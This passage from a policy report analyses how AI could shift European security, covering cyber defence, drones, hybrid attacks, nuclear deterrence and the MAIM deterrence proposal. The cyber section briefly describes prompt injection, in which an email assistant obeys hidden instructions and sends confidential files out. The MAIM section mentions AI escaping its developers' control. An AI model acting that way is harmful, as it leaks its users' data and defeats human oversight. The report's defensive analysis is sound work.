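But separation can fail without anyone noticing. CERT Polska found that many of the farms had divided their networks into sections, but the attackers had taken over the device that controlled access to all the sections. They entered the smaller heat and power plant through a private mobile network, where a wrong setting let any device contact any other. CERT Polska believes this setting is common in Poland and widely used elsewhere. Operators should therefore pay someone to try to cross their internal network boundaries, instead of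 relying on a diagram of them.

#### Working by hand and recovering

The smaller Polish plant kept its customers warm because its operators responded well after the turbine stopped. A state can prepare every essential service to respond to such failures. Water companies can practise running pumps without the central computer, and hospitals can keep paper forms and offline copies of patient records. These measures do not require AI as good as the attacker's. They need more staff than a fully automated service, and finance ministries may be tempted to cut those staff in a year without serious attacks.

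#### Shared incident response

Attackers who can run hundreds of agents may hit many targets at once. ENISA expects simultaneous incidents could exceed what national response teams can handle. Suppose the Baltic state has three such teams, each of which needs a week to clean up one hospital or utility, and attackers hit 30 on the same day. The last three victims would wait nine weeks for help, or one week if the state had 15 teams.

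No small country can afford to keep 15 teams ready for an attack that may never happen, so sharing them makes sense. The EU already has a Cybersecurity Reserve of trusted private companies, which governments can also use between attacks to search for weaknesses. The reserve would be much less useful if attackers hit ten countries in the same week. Governments should agree in advance who gets help first, because ministers will not want to send teams abroad while their own hospitals' systems are down.

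#### Controls on the defenders' own AI

AI tools can give attackers another way in. An assistant that reads a ministry's email may follow instructions an attacker has hidden in a message and send confidential files to someone outside. Simple errors can also bypass the usual controls. In February 2026 Microsoft confirmed that a bug had caused its Copilot assistant to summarise confidential emails for weeks, despite settings meant to prevent this.

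Csernatoni and Pawlak argue that EU rules are poorly suited to AI agents because they mostly concern the state of a product when it goes on sale. An agent's behaviour changes later with the data and tools it encounters. They want organisations to log what agents do, restrict what agents can access, and be able to suspend them. Their criticism is fair, and a ministry can act on it without waiting for new EU rules. For example, it can bar any assistant that reads secret files from sending messages to the outside world.

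### Whether AI will favour attack or defence

*The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) collects scholars' arguments that attackers or defenders have the advantage and considers how AI affects each one. The argument for attackers is largely that their task is easier. An attacker needs only one way in and loses little if an attempt fails, while a hospital has to protect all its systems and keep treating patients. Attackers can also adopt new tools without waiting for a committee's approval. Public services have many old systems, and AI makes it easier to understand their code and find flaws in it.

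The argument that AI favours defenders is stronger in the long run. If developers use AI to search their software for flaws before releasing it, fewer will be left to exploit. ENISA expects AI to help manufacturers secure their code in the long run and sees older products as the immediate problem. Defenders also know their networks and can watch them constantly, so an intruder has to stay hidden at every step. This advantage helps little if nobody responds to the warnings. ENISA cites research which found that in 75% of breaches, the unusual behaviour should have been visible in existing logs, but the signs were scattered across different tools and nobody acted on them.

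For the next few years, AI will probably help attackers more than defenders wherever organisations run old software and are slow to fix it, as in much of Europe's public sector. Attackers may also have powerful models before national defences are ready. GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, is building a national cyber defence that uses AI, and ITPro's *AI is getting better at security* says it may take five years. ENISA thinks open-weight models could match the mid-2026 frontier in about one year. Well-run organisations could still gain more from AI than attackers do, since most of the measures that would have stopped the attackers in Poland are ordinary, such as changing default passwords.

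A rival with a clear AI lead would upset this balance even for good defenders, because it could find flaws that their own tools miss. Csernatoni and Pawlak recommend what they call asymmetric resilience. Europe would spend heavily on AI-assisted defence, spare capacity and quick recovery, so that attackers gain little from disruption, rather than try to match American or Chinese offensive power. This would work well against sabotage like that in Poland but much less well against spying, because a government can't undo the loss of a secret. Ministries should therefore keep their most sensitive papers, such as negotiating positions and defence plans, on computers that aren't connected to the internet, even though this makes the papers slower to use.

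## Military attack and hybrid attack

In a war, a lead in AI would first appear in the software of drones and command posts that an army already owns. The war in Ukraine is the best evidence of how much difference that makes. Both sides have had strong reasons since 2022 to adopt whatever works, so their experience is a useful check on more ambitious forecasts.

### What Ukraine shows and what is still a forecast

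Cheap drones cause a large share of the casualties in Ukraine, but people have flown most of them. After a visit in 2024, Scharre reported in *Four Battlegrounds for Artificial Intelligence* that both sides relied mainly on remote pilots, whose drones depend completely on a communications link. Defenders can jam the link if it uses radio. Kunertova (2026) explains how AI offers a way round this in *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare*, a study for the Atlantic Council, an American think tank. A drone can work out its position by comparing its camera's view with stored satellite images, and it can recognise a target and steer itself through the last part of the flight. Many drones already fly part of a mission on autopilot while a person decides on the final attack. Large swarms that navigate, choose targets and attack without human help are still a forecast.

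An example with invented numbers shows why the link matters. Suppose a rival sends 1,000 drones at the Baltic state, which has 400 interceptors that each succeed 80% of the time. If jamming stops 70% of the drones, 300 get through, which the interceptors can handle. If the drones steer themselves and jamming stops only 10%, 900 get through. The interceptors destroy about 320 of those, and about 580 reach their targets. The state would need about 1,125 interceptors to stop all 900.

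AI has also sped up targeting. When a Ukrainian unit spots a target, it can share the location on an encrypted network, and whichever unit is free attacks. Other software uses sensor and signals data to suggest targets and forecast what supplies the troops will need. Much of this gain comes from connecting units, which takes good software but not a frontier model. Machines are forecast to run the whole sequence, from detection to attack, along an entire front. Kunertova rightly cautions that developers train these models on synthetic data or past wars, and the next war may look different.

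Deception could slow this process. Both armies in Ukraine use decoys, including cheap drones that Russia sends to draw fire from air defences. In 2019 an article in War on the Rocks proposed "fog of war machines", software that plans deception automatically. It might place dummy vehicles, generate false radio traffic and move troops when no satellite is overhead. No army is known to have such a system working at scale.

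ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable* reports that RAND researchers argue deception will keep working even against excellent AI, because combining data from many sensors is NP-hard, meaning that no known method always solves it quickly. This argument is weaker than it sounds, because it concerns the hardest cases and an attacker does not need a perfect picture of the battlefield to find a tank battalion.

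There is the least evidence about arms factories. Ukraine and Russia increased drone production mainly by using simple designs, many workshops and imported parts. AI can already help predict which parts will fail and how much ammunition an army will need, but factories that design and build new weapons with few workers do not yet exist. A rival that built them would have more weapons as well as better ones.

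### Drone incursions and sabotage

A hybrid attack is hostile action kept below the level of open war. Since 2025, European states have faced two kinds of drone incident, which differ mainly in how easy it is to tell who is responsible.

Military drones cross the eastern border, and their origin is usually clear. On 10 September 2025, about 20 Russian drones entered Poland, and the Polish air force shot down drones over its own territory for the first time. Later that month, a drone spent about 50 minutes over Romania and three Russian fighter jets spent 12 minutes in Estonian airspace, according to Bereziuk in *EU creates land, drone and sea “walls” to protect eastern flank*. Russia can claim that stray drones are accidents of its war in Ukraine, and some probably are.

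The European Council on Foreign Relations' *Buzzkill* describes how the incidents have since become more dangerous. In May 2026 a drone hit a block of flats in the Romanian city of Galați and exploded, injuring a 14-year-old and his mother. The Romanian military had tracked the drone and sent two F-16s, but they could not fire for operational and legal reasons. In late July Romania shot down three suspected Russian drones in three days.

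Small drones over airports and military bases are harder to trace, because someone inside the country or on a ship nearby probably launches them. Pilots in Germany reported 227 sightings in 2025. On 5 August 2026 the authorities found a drone carrying explosives at Leipzig airport. Security footage reportedly shows it striking the wing of a cargo plane, but the explosives did not go off. Russia is probably responsible for some of these flights, though nobody has proved who launched most of them. The European Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, also blames Russia for setting fire to air freight in Britain, Germany and Poland, and for damaging cables in the Baltic Sea.

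None of these cases depended on advanced AI. Drones, for example, can follow preprogrammed routes. But better AI would make such attacks easier to repeat. One operative could launch many drones that find their own targets without a radio link, leaving police no signal to trace. In the scenario Kunertova considers most plausible for the next decade, AI transforms armies without making open war more likely, while cable cuts, drone intimidation and break-ins at data centres become routine.

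### Whether China could make Russia's advantage decisive

Russia has years of practice in drone warfare. Antena 3's *NATO ridică o nouă „Cortină de Fier”, cu inteligență artificială* compares the network NATO is building, which links sensors to weapons, to one Russia developed during the war in Ukraine. But Kaja Kallas, the EU's foreign policy chief, said in October 2025 that Russia had "no capacity to launch an attack on the European Union today", though it could prepare one in the coming years (Delany 2025, *EU says drone defences not 'optional' in push to face Russia*). An attack on one small state would need much less capacity than an attack on the whole EU.

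Western export controls restrict Russia's supply of advanced chips, and many of its software engineers left after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine. These limits matter a great deal for training a frontier model but much less for putting AI in drones. A drone that recognises vehicles needs only a small processor, and a smuggler can hide thousands of these processors in one shipment.

Russia can already use open-weight models, and China could also offer it unpublished models, computing power and large quantities of drone parts. However, China's military AI may be less impressive than its civilian models. *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, Lathrop et al., 2026) reviewed more than 100 articles from journals and newspapers linked to the Chinese military, and found that Chinese military writers worry about scarce data, weak algorithms and commanders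 who do not understand AI well enough. Wang and colleagues warn that published articles may not match what the army does. But if the Chinese military is short of data, Russia has something valuable to trade, because it has recorded years of real combat and China has not.

Even with China's best models, Russia would probably have better AI than European forces only if those forces had lost American systems. China's factories could matter more than its models. If they supplied Russia with drones faster than Europe could build interceptors, Russia would not need better software.

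Russia seems unlikely to gain a decisive advantage over all of European NATO, even with Chinese help. A temporary advantage over a single Baltic state is much more plausible, but Russia would need large-scale Chinese supplies, and the United States would have to withhold its help during the first weeks, before European reinforcements arrived in strength.

China can weaken Europe's defences by withholding materials as well as by supplying Russia. CEPA, a Washington think tank, cites a *Financial Times* report that Beijing was refusing to meet Western arms makers' demand for germanium, a metal used in thermal cameras. Interceptors may need these cameras to find drones at night. Stockpiling germanium would be a cheap precaution compared with buying more missiles.

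### Dependence on American software and intelligence

European armed forces rely heavily on American satellites and intelligence for early warning and finding distant targets. In March 2025 the United States stopped sharing intelligence with Ukraine for about a week, which showed that it could use such dependence to pressure a partner during a war.

European militaries have more recently come to depend on American software. The Maven Smart System, made by the American company Palantir, combines satellite images, drone video and other data on one screen, marks possible targets and helps commanders match them to weapons. NATO bought a version in 2025. The US Army and its allies are also using Maven in their plan for the eastern flank, according to Military Times' *How the US Army, NATO are creating a new Eastern Flank Deterrence* (2025). The plan also relies on Merops, an American interceptor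 drone that Polish and Romanian troops have trained to use.

The plan, now called the Eastern Flank Deterrence Initiative (EFDI), is meant to offset Russia's advantages in troop numbers and speed of advance, according to documents obtained by the German newspaper *Bild* and described by Antena 3. If one part of the network fails, others take over its work. This protects the network if a Russian missile destroys a radar or command post, but offers little protection if the United States withdraws software that every part uses.

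If a European army lost Maven, its guns and its own radars would still work, but staff would have to combine the data by hand and would find fewer targets in time. Losing American satellite intelligence would probably be worse, because a government can replace software faster than it can build and launch satellites.

Kunertova recommends that NATO rehearse with backup systems for passing on information, and a European state could also rehearse for losing an American supplier. It should keep its own copy of all sensor data, in a format that other software can read, and run at least one exercise a year without Maven. European companies could supply part of a replacement. The German company Helsing, for example, already makes AI-guided strike drones, but a substitute for Maven would also have to connect the forces of many countries, which is harder than building a good drone.

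### Defence programmes and their progress

The European Commission proposed the EU's Defence Readiness Roadmap 2030 in October 2025. It includes the European Drone Defence Initiative, a layered system for detecting, tracking and stopping drones, and Eastern Flank Watch, which adds broader air and ground defences near Russia. The Independent's *5 European nations pledge millions to use Ukrainian know-how* describes a separate programme, LEAP, which five countries announced in February 2026 to build cheap air defences and autonomous drones.

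| Programme | Money | Planned dates |
|---|---|---|
| European Drone Defence Initiative (EU) | No cost estimate when proposed | First parts working by the end of 2026, complete by the end of 2027 |
| Eastern Flank Watch (EU) | No cost estimate when proposed | Complete by the end of 2028 |
| SAFE (EU) | €150 billion in loans for joint defence purchases of all kinds | Already available |
| EFDI (NATO and the US Army) | Spread across national budgets | First counter-drone capability in 2027 |
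| LEAP (France, Germany, Italy, Poland and the UK) | Millions of euros pledged | Production from early 2027 at best |

A confidential report by the European Defence Agency, an EU body, suggests that the EU's dates are too optimistic. According to Digi24's *„Investițiile s-au multiplicat”. Doar o treime dintre programele UE*, investment in counter-drone and very short-range air defence rose sixfold between 2024 and 2025, but the agency expects only about a third of the programmes to deliver by 2030. The EU seems unlikely to complete a drone defence system in 2027 if most of the national programmes that would supply it are still unfinished three years later. A few large programmes might provide most of the protection, but the agency also found that governments buy separately, lack places to test equipment and have too little capacity to make armed drones.

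EU countries are putting €18.9 billion into drone technology from 2024 to 2029, or about €3.2 billion a year across 27 states. Most of these countries concentrate on surveillance drones, which help detect an attack, but states also need affordable weapons to fire at the attackers. In 2025, the allies used jets worth millions against drones worth thousands over Poland.

LEAP is meant to fix this mismatch, but its budget looks small for five of Europe's largest military powers. According to Mandiner's *A háború negyedik évében ide is eljutottunk* (2026), even optimistically, production could start no sooner than a year after the announcement. Drone designs in Ukraine can change several times in that period.

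NATO's network has made more visible progress. MyPortal's *Το ΝΑΤΟ χτίζει αντι-drone τείχος από τη Φινλανδία μέχρι τη Μαύρη Θάλασσα* reports that engineers from 12 allied countries are learning to build their countries' parts of it. In a test in Romania, five specialists connected three different sensors to the national control centre in about four days. American and Romanian specialists then worked from 19 to 23 November 2026 on linking Romanian radars and Merops systems to the network, according to Mediafax's *Forțele Terestre Române și armata SUA consolidează apărarea aeriană pe flancul estic*.

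The full network would have thousands of sensors. At the pace of the Romanian test, one team would need about 4,000 days to connect 3,000 of them, and 20 teams would need 200 days. The work should speed up as teams connect more sensors of the same type, but differences between countries may slow it down. In DVIDS's *U.S. Army air defenders in Europe highlight the Eastern Flank Deterrence Initiative* (2026), Ben Johnston, a British major who works on the plan, says that joint work between one country's armed services is hard and that multinational work is "much harder."

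NATO also plans a zone along the border where drones and robots would meet an attack before soldiers do. 24 Канал's *Роботи і дрони замість піхоти* reports that people would still decide when to use lethal force. This safeguard is sensible, but it will slow the defenders if an officer has to ask a distant capital for permission. Kunertova wants allies to agree on the triggers for a response and delegate authority before a crisis. The jets over Galați are an example of forces detecting a threat but being unable to act on it.

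Ukraine can help with much of this. LEAP draws on Ukrainian expertise, and Poland already works with Ukraine on training and drone manufacturing. Ukraine's data may be more valuable than its designs, because developers use thousands of videos of drone strikes to train software to recognise targets. European governments should seek lasting access to this footage, for example in return for money and computing power. They would still need to collect their own footage, since software trained on footage of Ukrainian fields may perform badly in a Finnish forest.

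### Can numbers make up for inferior AI?

Burdette (2026), in *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare*, a RAND report with several co-authors, recommends that the US military use AI in ways that exploit large numbers, deception, local initiative and cyber resilience. Part of the argument rests on Lanchester's square law, a model of attrition from the First World War. It assumes that every unit can fire at any enemy unit, so a larger force both shoots more and spreads the enemy's fire more thinly. A side's fighting strength is then:

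quality × number²

ScienceBlog describes a hypothetical battle between 300 excellent robotic fighters and 950 cheap ones, in which each excellent fighter is nine times as lethal as a cheap one. A force's strength is calculated as its lethality times the square of its numbers, which gives 9 × 300², or 810,000, for the excellent force and 950², or 902,500, for the cheap one. The cheap force wins with about 300 aircraft left. The ninefold advantage comes from 1945, when German jets faced American propeller aircraft, and RAND's researchers think it is probably about the most anyone can expect against a capable opponent.

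Cost strengthens the argument. RAND estimates that China's crewed J-20 costs 4.7 times as much as a robotic fighter would. At that price ratio, the 950 cheap aircraft would cost about a third less than the 300 excellent ones. With equal budgets, the cheap force would be 4.7 times as large and could overcome a quality advantage of up to about 22 to 1.

The result depends heavily on the assumption that everyone can fire at once. If better AI lets the rival find small groups and destroy them one at a time, a force's strength grows only in proportion to its size. The cheap force would then need nine times as many aircraft to match a ninefold advantage, and with equal budgets it could match an advantage of at most 4.7 to 1. Nobody knows how to convert an AI lead of, say, 12 months into such a ratio.

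Dispersal and decoys also fail if the attacker can identify enough of the decoys. Suppose a state hides ten missile launchers among 90 decoys, and the attacker has 40 missiles that always hit their targets. If the attacker's AI can't tell launchers from decoys, the attacker destroys about four launchers. If the AI correctly rules out half the decoys, the attacker destroys about seven. If it rules out two-thirds, only 40 possible targets remain and the state loses every launcher. The state can respond by moving the launchers or adding decoys, but it needs to test its decoys against the best AI it can get, because newer systems may recognise decoys that fooled older ones.

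Stockpiles work well for goods that age slowly, such as shells, fuel, generators and explosives, but less well for complete drones, which can become obsolete in storage. The European Defence Agency favours factories that can expand production quickly over large stores of finished drones. A reasonable compromise is to store motors, batteries and warheads, and install the newest processors and software when a crisis begins.

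A state with weaker AI can also attack the rival's AI. Kunertova's experts thought the likeliest methods were blinding sensors, feeding the system confusing data, cutting undersea cables and spying on suppliers' laboratories. They expected adversaries to use these methods against NATO, but most would also work against NATO's adversaries. High-power microwaves can damage the electronics of a whole drone swarm at a low cost per shot, though only at short range. They should also work on drones that jamming can't stop. Her study did not test whether these methods would compensate for a large gap in AI. In the workshop for the study, participants considered a drone attack on the Baltic region and ranked the possible responses by how likely they were to escalate the conflict, not by how well they would work.

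*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, RAND, 2026) advises the United States to put resilience and countermeasures ahead of winning the AI race. The advice suits European states even better, since they are not in a position to win it. Against a rival whose models are 6 to 12 months ahead, numbers, decoys and stockpiles should usually be enough, because armies take longer than that to turn a better model into weapons and trained units. A lead of several years would be much harder to offset, since the rival would have time to build new sensors and weapons around its AI.

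A defender cannot rely on numbers against a rival that has more of everything. If Chinese factories gave Russia twice as many drones as the Baltic state and its allies could field, the defenders' drones would have to be four times as good to break even under the square law. If Russia also had better AI, the defenders would depend on reinforcements from the rest of Europe arriving before their interceptors ran out.

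## Whether deterrence would still work

A state that would lose a conventional war may still avoid one if the attacker fears nuclear retaliation. Deterrence means persuading an adversary not to act by making the act look too harmful to the adversary or too unlikely to succeed. Nuclear deterrence depends on second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons even after an enemy strikes first.

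In a March 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, argue that nuclear weapons limit what even a far more advanced state can do to a country that has them. Between nuclear powers, the side that cares more about an issue can often hold out against the side with more money and weapons. The United States and South Korea together have an economy about a thousand times the size of North Korea's, yet they have little influence over it on matters it cares about. A rival with much better AI would face the same limit, provided its target's nuclear weapons could survive an attack.

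The limit covers only vital matters such as territory and the survival of the state. No one would believe a government that threatened nuclear war over a suspended cloud service or a break-in at a hospital.

### The British and French forces

France has four nuclear-armed submarines and has kept at least one on patrol since 1972, according to AP (2026). Each submarine can carry 16 missiles, each with several warheads. Submarines carry more than 80% of France's roughly 290 warheads. Rafale jets carry the rest on cruise missiles with a range of about 500 km, which France would use as a final warning before a larger strike. Britain also has four missile submarines and keeps at least one at sea, but it has no other nuclear weapons of its own. Its Trident missiles are American-made, so the United States could weaken the British force over several years by withdrawing technical support.

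Britain and France have never tried to match Russia's arsenal of about 5,500 warheads. Instead, they sized their forces to get through Moscow's missile defences (Gottemoeller, 2021). That can be enough to deter an attack, because a few dozen to a few hundred warheads could destroy a society, as Glaser notes in *The End of MAD*. But a small arsenal leaves little margin if an enemy gets better at finding submarines or shooting down missiles.

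On 2 March 2026 President Macron announced that France would add warheads for the first time since at least 1992. France will also stop publishing the size of its arsenal, which the Atlantic Council's *What Macron's changes to French nuclear policy mean for European security* describes as a way to complicate an enemy's planning. It may also send nuclear-armed aircraft to allied countries for short periods. The Los Angeles Times' *Macron says France will allow temporary deployment of nuclear-armed jets* (2026) lists Britain, Germany, Poland, the Netherlands, Belgium, Greece, Sweden and Denmark as being in talks about this. The French president alone would still decide whether to use the weapons.

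Fayet (2026), in *La dissuasion nucléaire française à l'épreuve d'un nouvel ordre européen*, traces the idea behind the policy, that events abroad can affect France's vital interests, to a 1972 government white paper. The practical steps are new. By July, Germany had temporarily hosted a nuclear-capable Rafale at Nörvenich, near Cologne (Höller, 2026, *Backed by France, Macron sees Germany as nuclear-deterrence 'vanguard' in Europe*). In October, Ruitenberg (2026), in *France, UK carry out joint airborne nuclear-strike exercise for first time*, reported that a French force that had operated alone since the 1960s had held an exercise with Britain.

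None of the three Baltic states was on the March list. A Baltic state's protection depends on whether Russia believes that the United States, France or Britain would risk its own cities for it. Darya Dolzikova of RUSI, a British defence institute, says in The Kyiv Independent's *How Europe is rediscovering the bomb* (2026) that Russia only has to be unsure that France would hold back. Even that uncertainty depends on who governs France. *Macron's Nuclear Gamble* (Jaques-Apke and Wojtowicz, 2026) describes the plan as a race against French domestic politics, and France elects a new president in 2027.

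### Finding submarines

Hendrycks and colleagues worry that AI able to find submarines could end mutual vulnerability, in which neither side can disarm the other. Machine learning could combine faint signals from thousands of sensors, including sonar, detectors that pick up a steel hull's effect on the magnetic field, and satellites that look for wakes. Ordinary internet cables can also act as enormous underwater microphones, and cheap uncrewed ships can carry sonar for weeks, according to an article published by City St George's, a London university. According to a version of the article in the UK Defence Journal, by the 2030s sensors may detect objects in the oceans as well as radar detects them in the skies.

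Most submarine specialists doubt that AI will make missile submarines easy to find. Sanchez (2026), in *Seeing Through "Transparent Oceans"*, examined quantum sensors, satellites, advanced acoustics and AI. He found that only AI applied to passive sonar, which listens without making a sound, would improve detection, and only gradually. He considers a threat to missile submarines in the coming decades highly unlikely. Stefanick (2025), in *Undersea nuclear forces*, expects these submarines to remain reliable for at least 20 years. Nuclear submarines are already so quiet that they occasionally collide. Software can't fully make up for quieter submarines and a noisier sea, because a more sensitive detector also raises more false alarms.

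Stefanick also argues that new technology should help a navy protect its own submarines before it helps a distant enemy find them, because sensors are easier to install and maintain near home. He studied American, Russian and Chinese submarines, but his argument also applies to Britain and France. Their submarines leave Scotland and Brittany for waters where NATO navies are strong, and Russia would have to keep a sensor network working there to find them. Britain is also planning Atlantic Bastion, a network of frigates, uncrewed vessels and AI-assisted listening devices that FPRI (2025), an American think tank, describes as a counter to Russian submarines. It should make it harder for a Russian submarine to wait unnoticed outside the Scottish base.

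China could help Russia more with software than with sensors, because its sensor network covers the western Pacific. Graham and Singer describe this network, which has five layers from the seabed to space, in *China's burgeoning undersea sensor net aims to turn the ocean transparent*. However, the Chinese and Russian navies did share tracking data in real time during an exercise in August 2025.

The difficulty of finding nuclear-armed submarines, a common reason for confidence in deterrence, is much less reassuring for Europe than for the United States. Winter-Levy points out that an attacker must find every submarine at the same moment, with no margin for error. But if France has one submarine on patrol, the attacker has to search for only that one, because the others would be in port or under repair, where satellites can see them. In *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, Pimpale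 argues that a surprise attack in peacetime is the most feasible kind because only a handful of submarines are in unknown places. The attacker can also begin its search at the harbour mouth.

### The arithmetic of one boat

Suppose an enemy has a 50% chance of finding each submarine at sea. If there are two submarines and the searches are independent, the enemy has a 25% chance of finding both, so the chance that at least one survives is 75%. But if the enemy's success depends on one breakthrough that exposes every submarine, that chance is only 50%, the same as with a single submarine.

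The truth probably lies between these cases. Let c be the chance of a breakthrough that exposes every boat, and p the chance of finding any given boat without one. With n boats at sea, the chance that at least one survives is:

(1 − c) × (1 − pⁿ)

The middle column below sets c at 20% and p at 37.5%, which keeps each boat's overall chance of discovery at 50%.

| Boats at sea | Independent searches | 20% chance of a shared breakthrough | Everything depends on one breakthrough |
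|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 75% | 69% | 50% |
| 4 | 94% | 78% | 50% |
| 8 | 99.6% | 80% | 50% |

Going from one boat to two helps far more than going from four to eight. Extra boats of the same design cannot reduce the risk below the 20% that they all share. A large navy can tolerate a moderate improvement in an enemy's search methods, but a navy with one boat at sea is fully exposed to it.

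The numbers are invented, and specialists would put the chance of discovery far below 50%. Even at 50%, an attacker would run a one-in-two risk of losing its largest cities.

### Mobile forces and missile defence

Unlike Britain and France, Russia and China also put nuclear missiles on trucks, which they hide in tunnels or under netting and move at night. AI can shrink the area an attacker has to search by sorting through satellite images and intercepted signals much faster than human analysts. Winter-Levy and Lalwani think simple countermeasures such as decoy vehicles would still leave the attacker uncertain.

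The nearest European equivalent is the French Rafale force, which normally operates from three sites. Sending some of the jets to Germany or Poland gives an attacker more airfields to watch and hit. Spreading them out helps less if AI lets the attacker follow each jet, so allies should prepare more airfields than they expect to use.

Better missile defence threatens a small nuclear force more than a large one. Suppose a submarine survives an attack and fires 80 warheads in response. A defence that stops 90% of them lets eight through, which would be a catastrophe for the attacker, while one that stops 99% lets through fewer than one on average. Against 800 warheads, a 99% defence would still let through eight.

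Nobody is close to that. A defence has less than 30 minutes to track warheads moving at 20 times the speed of sound and tell them from decoys. Decoys also cost much less than interceptors. Winter-Levy cites a possible American system that would cost about $3.5 trillion over 20 years, or $175 billion a year, and might stop North Korea's missiles but not Russia's. Russia's economy is about a fifteenth the size of America's. France is still taking precautions. The Atlantic Council cites concern about getting through Russian air defences as a reason for the extra warheads. Felstead's *Strategic shift* reports that the submarine Le Vigilant fired an M51.3 missile off Brittany in October 2026. AP reports that the upgraded M51 is better at penetrating missile defences.

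### Attacks on command systems

An attacker could also try to stop the order to retaliate from reaching the submarine. LawAI, a legal research institute, notes that the weapons are not on a network that anyone could hack directly, but the systems that transmit launch orders may be vulnerable. Winter-Levy thinks cyber attack is the most plausible way for AI to weaken deterrence, and the hardest to assess.

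Nuclear command systems are probably among a state's best-protected networks, and an attacker that stayed inside one for months would risk discovery. The attacker also couldn't test its tools on the real target, because the test might look like the start of a war.

As a further safeguard, each of Britain's nuclear-armed submarines carries a sealed "letter of last resort" from the prime minister, which may contain an order to retaliate. The commander opens it after concluding that a nuclear strike has destroyed the country. An attacker would therefore gain little by killing the prime minister and cutting communications. The letter is less useful if a cyber attack cuts London's communications without destroying the city, because the commander would have to work out whether the country had been destroyed.

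Fear of such an attack could do harm even if the attack would fail. Winter-Levy and Lalwani warn in an earlier analysis, *Could AI Change Nuclear Deterrence* (2025), that states may cut the number of steps needed to launch. This would make retaliation more certain but leave fewer chances to catch a false alarm.

### How sure an attacker would have to be

The case that AI could end mutual vulnerability is strongest if it progresses very fast. Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, thinks a state with a large lead in AI might be able to disarm a nuclear rival by the mid-2030s. Past defences kept up because each side had time to respond to the other. But from the 1960s to the 1980s, the US Navy was quite good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisy and had to pass through narrow waters, and the Soviet Union was slow to adapt. If AI advances in months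 and navies adapt in years, a similar period of weakness could begin suddenly.

European states might not notice that their deterrent was weakening. They would probably not see a rival run better software on recordings it already had, although everyone would see it fill the Atlantic with sensors or build thousands of interceptors.

The main reply is that a leader would have to trust the AI's findings. Lalwani asks whether an American president, told that an AI system had located all of China's nuclear weapons with complete certainty, would believe it. Nobody can rehearse a disarming strike. Edward Geist of RAND, whose work the two discuss, argues that AI could also help the defender plan deceptions. This reply works only if leaders judge the technology sensibly, because a Russian president who wrongly believed he had found the French submarine would be as dangerous as one who had found it.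 *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (Horowitz, 2026) argues that the nuclear risks states will take depend on their beliefs about AI progress as well as on the progress itself.

Strategists also disagree about how much of an enemy's nuclear arsenal an attacker would need to destroy. Some think destroying 90% would be worthless, because the remaining 10% would still devastate the attacker. Others, whose view has long influenced American policy, see a great difference between losing two cities and losing 20. Both views imply that France itself is fairly safe, since even a small chance of losing Moscow is a strong reason not to attack it.

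A Baltic state is less safe than France. Russia might never risk a strike on France and still conclude that France would not fire its nuclear missiles over a Baltic border town, because it was unsure whether its one submarine on patrol could survive. AI would therefore probably weaken the protection that nuclear states offer their allies before it weakened their ability to deter attacks on themselves. That makes the interceptors and reinforcements on NATO's eastern flank more important, because they reduce the need for a nuclear threat that Russia might doubt.

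### What would help

More boats at sea would help most, but a new submarine takes many years to build. In a crisis, Britain or France could send out a second boat if one were ready, although Russia might read this as preparation for war. A cheaper step is for the two countries to coordinate so that each always has a boat on patrol in a different area. Pimpale notes that alliances may force an attacker to disable several arsenals at once. In the table above, a second independent boat raises the chance that at least one survives from 50% to 75%. Coordination works only if Russia thinks each country would retaliate for an attack on the other, and if one breakthrough would not expose both submarine designs.

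Navies can confuse a search by playing recordings of a submarine through underwater loudspeakers. Drones could carry the loudspeakers, and Furgolle (2026) reports that growing civilian activity under the sea has made commercial underwater vehicles cheaper. A navy should also test whether the best AI it can get can find its submarines in its own recordings. The need for this test is a good reason to seek access to frontier models for the navy as well as for cyber agencies.

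For communications, the aim is several routes that do not share software, including some that use no digital equipment. Winter-Levy and Lalwani recommend that governments search their nuclear systems now for flaws that advanced AI could exploit. This search would be worth doing even if AI progress slowed.

Horowitz lists Britain, France, the United States and China, but not Russia, as states that have said they will keep AI out of key decisions on nuclear weapons. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* supports human control but calls it insufficient, because the nuclear states have agreed no definitions and no way to hold one another to account. An officer who has two minutes to approve a machine's recommendation is formally in control but can barely check it. A submarine that can survive an attack gives its government time to find out what happened.

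### Threatening AI projects instead

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose another kind of deterrence, aimed at the AI race itself. Under "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction" (MAIM), a state that made an aggressive bid for AI dominance would expect its rivals to disable its AI project before it succeeded.

Hendrycks and his co-authors argue that a state with vastly superior AI could threaten the survival of others, as could an AI system that escaped its developers' control, so rivals would have a strong motive to act. They also assume that rivals could detect a dangerous project early and disable it far more easily than they could build their own. They conclude that if every state knew this, none would try for dominance. To keep deterrence stable, they want states to make clear what would provoke a response, build large data centres away from cities and allow more transparency.

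In the RAND commentary *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) object that threatening to sabotage such a project is "unilateral and coercive". *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, published in AI Frontiers, replies that this mistakes self-defence for aggression. It argues that the state seeking total dominance is the coercive one, and that a threat to stop it can be proportionate.

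The reply is convincing when a state is plainly trying to dominate everyone else, but much less so when nobody can tell whether it is. From outside, a bid for dominance may look like a company training its next commercial model. With nuclear deterrence, a state retaliates after an attack that everyone can see, whereas MAIM requires it to act first, based on an estimate of what a rival's project will become.

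An intelligence service could often mistake harmless AI projects for bids for dominance. Suppose five of 100 large projects are real bids, and the service correctly flags 90% of those but also flags 10% of the harmless ones. It will flag 4.5 real bids and 9.5 harmless projects, so about two-thirds of its warnings will be false. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues more generally that reliable observation is harder than MAIM's proponents acknowledge. Anthropic's research relied on unreleased models, which supports this argument. Wildeford is also sceptical in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*.

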